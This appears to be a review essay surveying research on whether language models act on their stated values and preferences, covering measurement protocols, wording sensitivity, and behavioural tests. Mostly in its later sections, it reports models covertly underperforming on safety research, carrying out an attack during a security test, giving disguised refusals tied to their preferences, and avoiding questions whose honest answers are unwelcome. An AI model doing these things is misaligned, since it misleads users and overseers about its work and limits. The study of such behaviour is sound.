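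When models had to choose a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two varied widely from model to model. The researchers then allowed "equal preference" and "depends" in the abstract questions only, and left these neutral answers out of the ranking. The correlation rose for many models, and for Llama 3.1 405B it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

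A researcher could therefore report that the same model broadly acts on its stated values or that it does not act on them, and both reports would follow from a defensible protocol. The 0.7 isn't necessarily the true figure, because at least 48% of every model's answers to the abstract questions were neutral and the improved ranking uses only the comparisons where the model chose a side. That is sensible for finding a model's firm priorities, but it doesn't measure how the model ranks the values in the other comparisons. The near-zero figures are no more trustworthy, because some models chose a neutral answer in nearly every dilemma and left little to rank.

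The relationship with capability also depended on the protocol. More capable models had better-matched rankings when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, with a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models, but there was no clear relationship in the other two set-ups. Studies of this kind should at least publish the share of neutral answers, because readers cannot tell from a ranking alone whether it omits half of the responses or none.

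### Moral dilemmas and a biased stack of questions

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) checked an earlier study that had reported which groups each language model preferred to save in the Moral Machine dilemmas. In these dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the respondent decides who dies.

They found that the original program for generating the dilemmas hadn't balanced which option appeared as "Case 1". The option that spared older people, for example, appeared as "Case 1" about three times as often as "Case 2". A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favour the old over the young, men over women, and pets over people. Llama 2 7B leaned towards "Case 1", and its apparent moral preferences followed the imbalance.

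After correcting this, Oh and Demberg gave four models each dilemma in 16 forms, which differed in labels, order, punctuation and small details of phrasing. Llama 2 7B never gave the same answer to all 16 forms of a dilemma, while Llama 3.1 70B did so for 12.61% of the dilemmas. This standard is harsh, since a single different answer among the 16 counts as failure. With the original labels, a typical alteration changed the larger model's answer about one time in six, and the model was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets.

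When one option killed people and the other spared them, the models usually chose correctly under all the wordings, so misunderstanding the task doesn't fully explain their instability. Their answers became unstable when the values conflicted, which is the situation a survey of moral preferences is supposed to measure.

### Counting wordings instead of repetitions

Most of these studies reword the question and describe how much the answers change. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) also build the rewording into the significance test. They study market research in which a model plays many imaginary customers, but their reasoning applies to any survey that puts reworded questions to a model.

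Researchers asked each simulated customer about buying sneakers, using many equivalent wordings. They split the wordings into two groups and tested whether customers preferred the sneakers more under one group of wordings than the other. Since the product was the same, a sound test should find a difference only about 5% of the time. With 50 customers and five wordings per group, a standard test found a difference more than half the time for seven of the ten models.

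If the word "trainers" makes the model slightly more likely to say yes, it does so for many of the customers at once. The standard test still treats all 50 answers as independent, so adding customers makes a false result caused by the wording look more certain.

Helm and Priebe's alternative treats each wording as the unit of evidence. For wording j, they average the difference between the two messages over all the customers and call it dⱼ. With M wordings, the test statistic is

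T = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_M) / M

They then randomly flip the signs of the d's many times and count how often the result is at least as far from zero as the real T. If the two messages are equivalent, the flips shouldn't matter, and an extreme T will be rare. This test kept false alarms close to 5%.

The number of wordings limits how small the p-value can be. Six wordings have 64 possible patterns of signs. If all six differences have the same sign, only two patterns are as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/64, or about 3%. With five wordings, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold however many times the researcher repeats each question. Helm and Priebe therefore advise spending a fixed budget on more wordings before more repetitions.

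The test protects against accidents of phrasing within one model, but the result may not hold for other models. When Helm and Priebe compared sneakers with boots, Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model preferred the sneakers and the Qwen model of the same size preferred the boots.

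## Do models do what they say they prefer?

Studies test a stated preference by checking whether the model acts on it, but they differ in what they count as acting. Some ask the model to choose between options in a described scenario, some have it carry out its choice, and some measure its behaviour in a separate task, such as how good an essay it writes. A model could follow its stated preferences in every scenario and still write equally good essays for causes it ranks high and low, so a result from one kind of test can't be assumed to hold for the others.

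### Choices in described situations

*Knowing But Not Doing* compares a values questionnaire with scenario choices. The questionnaire has 40 short portraits of people, and respondents rate how much each one resembles them. The ratings give scores for ten values, including security, achievement and benevolence. For the scenarios, the researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible actions, each expressing one of the ten values. Respondents chose from four actions at a time. In one scenario, a parent is upset that an ex-partner plans to take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house without discussing it first. The options include insisting on being consulted in future and reminding him of the family's traditions.

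The correlation between questionnaire scores and scenario choices was 0.32 for ten models and 0.41 for 47 people. By this measure, models' choices match their stated values about as closely as people's do. The difference between the two correlations means little because each is based on only ten values.

Neither figure necessarily shows a failure to act on values. When the researchers named a value, four of the models picked the matching action 88.7% of the time, so these models could usually tell which action went with which value. But good advice depends on the circumstances as well as on values. Someone who cares deeply about tradition may still doubt that a reminder about family traditions will help with the ex-partner. If one of the four actions is the most sensible, respondents with different values will tend to choose it. That would explain why the scenario choices of every pair of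 models correlated at 0.99 or higher. It explains the human results less well, because individual people varied a great deal.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, found a similar mismatch when models diagnosed medical cases from descriptions. The models often rated a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their diagnoses implied.

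### Choices the model has to carry out

Wang and colleagues object that the hypothetical cases used by Gu and colleagues gave the models no reason to treat the choices as real, and that the models' answers had no consequences. The same objection applies to the Reddit scenarios, but less strongly, because many people ask chatbots for personal advice, and recommending an action to a worried parent is an ordinary use of a model.

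In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 20 models had to do whatever task they chose. One experiment offered a batch of items or a batch twice as large, such as 40 or 80 temperatures to convert from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Some tasks were tedious, like the conversions, and others were creative, like inventing metaphors. For the same length of output, models were usually more likely to pick the smaller batch when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models.

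In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all favoured questions written to elicit the kind of text that models produce when free to write about anything. All 20 avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. If chatbots do the same in ordinary use, people may get less help with the questions where they most need a frank answer.

The design borrows from experimental economics, where participants have to live with their choices and so have a reason to choose what they really want. For a model, the only stake is the task itself, which gives it a reason to choose carefully only if it matters to the model which task it does. The researchers can't assume this because it is part of what they want to find out. Some of the choices also have other explanations. A model that picks a short list of conversions over a long one may be avoiding errors rather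 than tedium, since a longer list offers more chances to make a mistake.

These experiments also can't show whether models do what they say they prefer, because the researchers didn't collect separate stated preferences to compare with the choices. They establish that models choose consistently when the choice determines what work they do, which is a stronger result than consistency in hypothetical choices. They don't show that a model works harder on the tasks it prefers.

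### Advice and refusals

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) directly compared what models say they prefer with what they do. They asked five models from two unnamed companies about 72 entities that could receive donations. Each model compared the entities in pairs and also ranked 36 of them in a single answer. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. They then tested the models in fresh conversations, so the earlier answers couldn't influence the results.

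When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, all five models gave recommendations that closely matched their stated preferences, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also more often refused to advise when the choice involved less-preferred entities, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

The models' reasons for refusing also changed. For the best-liked quarter of the entities, three of the models nearly always described the donation as a personal decision. For the least-liked quarter, they did so 51–61% of the time and more often cited a need to stay neutral. A user who received one of these refusals could not tell that it was related to the model's ranking of the entities.

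The near-perfect correlations for advice are less surprising than they look because "Which of these do you prefer?" and "Which of these should I donate to?" are similar questions. The researchers had also told the models that they understood the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The result is perhaps best read as evidence that the models answer very consistently when a question is reworded. It still matters because advice is one of the main things people want from chatbots, and the survey predicted it very well.

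### Does a preferred cause improve the work?

Slama and colleagues also tested whether preferences affect performance. They gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular entity. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred, one showed signs of the opposite, and two showed no clear relationship.

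Even where accuracy clearly rose with preference, the effect was tiny. One model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.64 with its preferences, but it rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, so even a very small rise can produce a correlation of this size when there are thousands of questions per entity.

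Slama and colleagues then tried agentic tasks, in which a model works through several steps with tools such as web search. They found no effect of preference on general research tasks or on computer security challenges. As they acknowledge, this is weak evidence that there is no effect. They could test only ten entities per model, on 53 research tasks and 16 security challenges, and would probably have missed a difference as small as the one in the reading questions.

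Zhou and Ackerman designed a more informative test for the seven models whose choices they had predicted so accurately. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompts described a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving the lives of people from a given country or enacting a political policy. Each model did the same piece of work twice, once for an outcome it had ranked high and once for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of three language models then picked the better version without seeing which outcome each was written for.

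The essay written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. It should have won more often if the preferences motivated the models. Larger differences in preference didn't raise the win rate, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote.

A null result like this could also arise if the models were already writing as well as they could, or if the judges couldn't tell good work from slightly better work. To check, Zhou and Ackerman kept the outcome the same and added a plea to one of the two prompts, stressing how important the competition was and how well the model had to perform. The version with the plea won 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect the improvement. Any sizeable effect of a preferred outcome should therefore have shown up in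 the same set-up.

The models probably didn't ignore the sentence about the sponsor, though the plea alone doesn't rule that out. When the sponsor's money would go to a harmful cause, the work was worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons against work from prompts that named no cause. The effect was largest for grant abstracts, where the work won 29.9%. These figures exclude outright refusals.

So models can do poorer work when the cause is bad enough. This doesn't contradict the main result, that a higher place in the ranking doesn't improve a model's writing, because the harmful causes didn't come from the models' own rankings. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to reject, and the poorer work may be a mild form of refusal. But it does mean we can't conclude from the experiment that models are indifferent to the consequences of their work.

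The two studies are compatible because Zhou and Ackerman's comparisons would not detect an effect as small as the one Slama and colleagues found in two models. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences whenever a task involves helping a user. If so, preferences should matter most where being helpful doesn't determine the answer, as in the choice between two charities.

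### Is the questionnaire at fault?

These stated preferences may predict so little because researchers ask about the wrong things. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve instruction-tuned models two questionnaires written for people, one on the Big Five personality traits and one on self-control. They then tested the models on tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether a model changes its answer to a moral dilemma when the user disagrees.

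Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists expect in people, close to the 50% that chance would produce. Telling a model to adopt an agreeable personality raised its self-rated agreeableness but had no clear effect on how readily it gave in to the user.

These results leave open whether the models' self-reports are uninformative or human personality traits are a poor way to describe a language model. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The 25 models answered each item 30 times. Their answers fell into five consistent groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and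 verbosity.

Contreras then collected the models' replies to 20 ordinary user prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same five qualities. The correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings averaged 0.09. The human ratings agreed moderately well with separate ratings by language models (0.51), so they weren't just noise. Even for guardedness, the quality people rated most reliably, the correlation with self-reports was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as much more guarded.

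Verbosity was the exception, with a correlation of 0.40. That correlation is uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero, and the models' self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words they wrote. Better items therefore didn't solve the problem. The format may still be part of the cause, because Contreras's rating-scale items and scenario items on the same topics ranked the models in unrelated orders.

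*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether they were cautious in general. In people, such specific intentions correlate with later behaviour at about 0.47, while the correlation for broad personality traits rarely exceeds 0.20. A personality test would therefore be a poor predictor of behaviour in a card game even if models were just like people.

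Contreras compared models with each other, but Kocielnik and colleagues looked for variation within each of their 11 models. They ran each model about 54 times on each task under different conditions and checked whether its behavior varied with the intentions or attitudes it reported. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between these reports and behavior was 0.40 across risk-taking, honesty and giving in to the user. Personality traits predicted almost nothing in that setup.

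Including a fourth task, on implicit bias, lowered the average to 0.25, because on that task models gave more stereotyped answers in the runs where they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias.

The 0.40 figure is close to the human one, but the model's questionnaire answers were still in the conversation when it did the task. When the researchers moved the task to a new conversation, the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but the one for giving in to the user fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive correlation across all the tasks.

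The models' self-reports about giving in to users were fairly similar in the two set-ups, but their behaviour differed. This suggests that answering the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour it seemed to predict. Users don't usually begin a chat with a questionnaire, so the results from separate conversations are the better guide to ordinary use.

Another remedy is to infer preferences from behaviour. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three language models 15 tests of the kind economists use to measure generosity and concern for the environment. The models also played three games in which their own gain could conflict with their partner's or with the environment. Their choices in the tests gave a partner's money about as much weight as their own, but their choices in the games gave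 it almost none. Preferences fitted to the tests didn't consistently predict play in the games, while models of behaviour fitted to one game had some success in predicting play in the others. To predict how a language model will act in a particular setting, researchers may do better to observe it in a similar one than to improve their questions.

### Evidence from frontier models

Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, because of the cost, and recent findings suggest caution about extending their null results to those models. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (November 2026) reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. This resembles the effect of harmful causes in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, so their null result for preferred rewards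 shouldn't be taken as evidence that a model will work equally well on a task it objects to.

The UK AI Security Institute (October 2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, described a model that carried out an attack during a security test, although, when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. The null results suggest that a model with alarming stated preferences may never act on them. But if stated preferences predict behavior so poorly, good answers are also weak evidence that a model will behave well.
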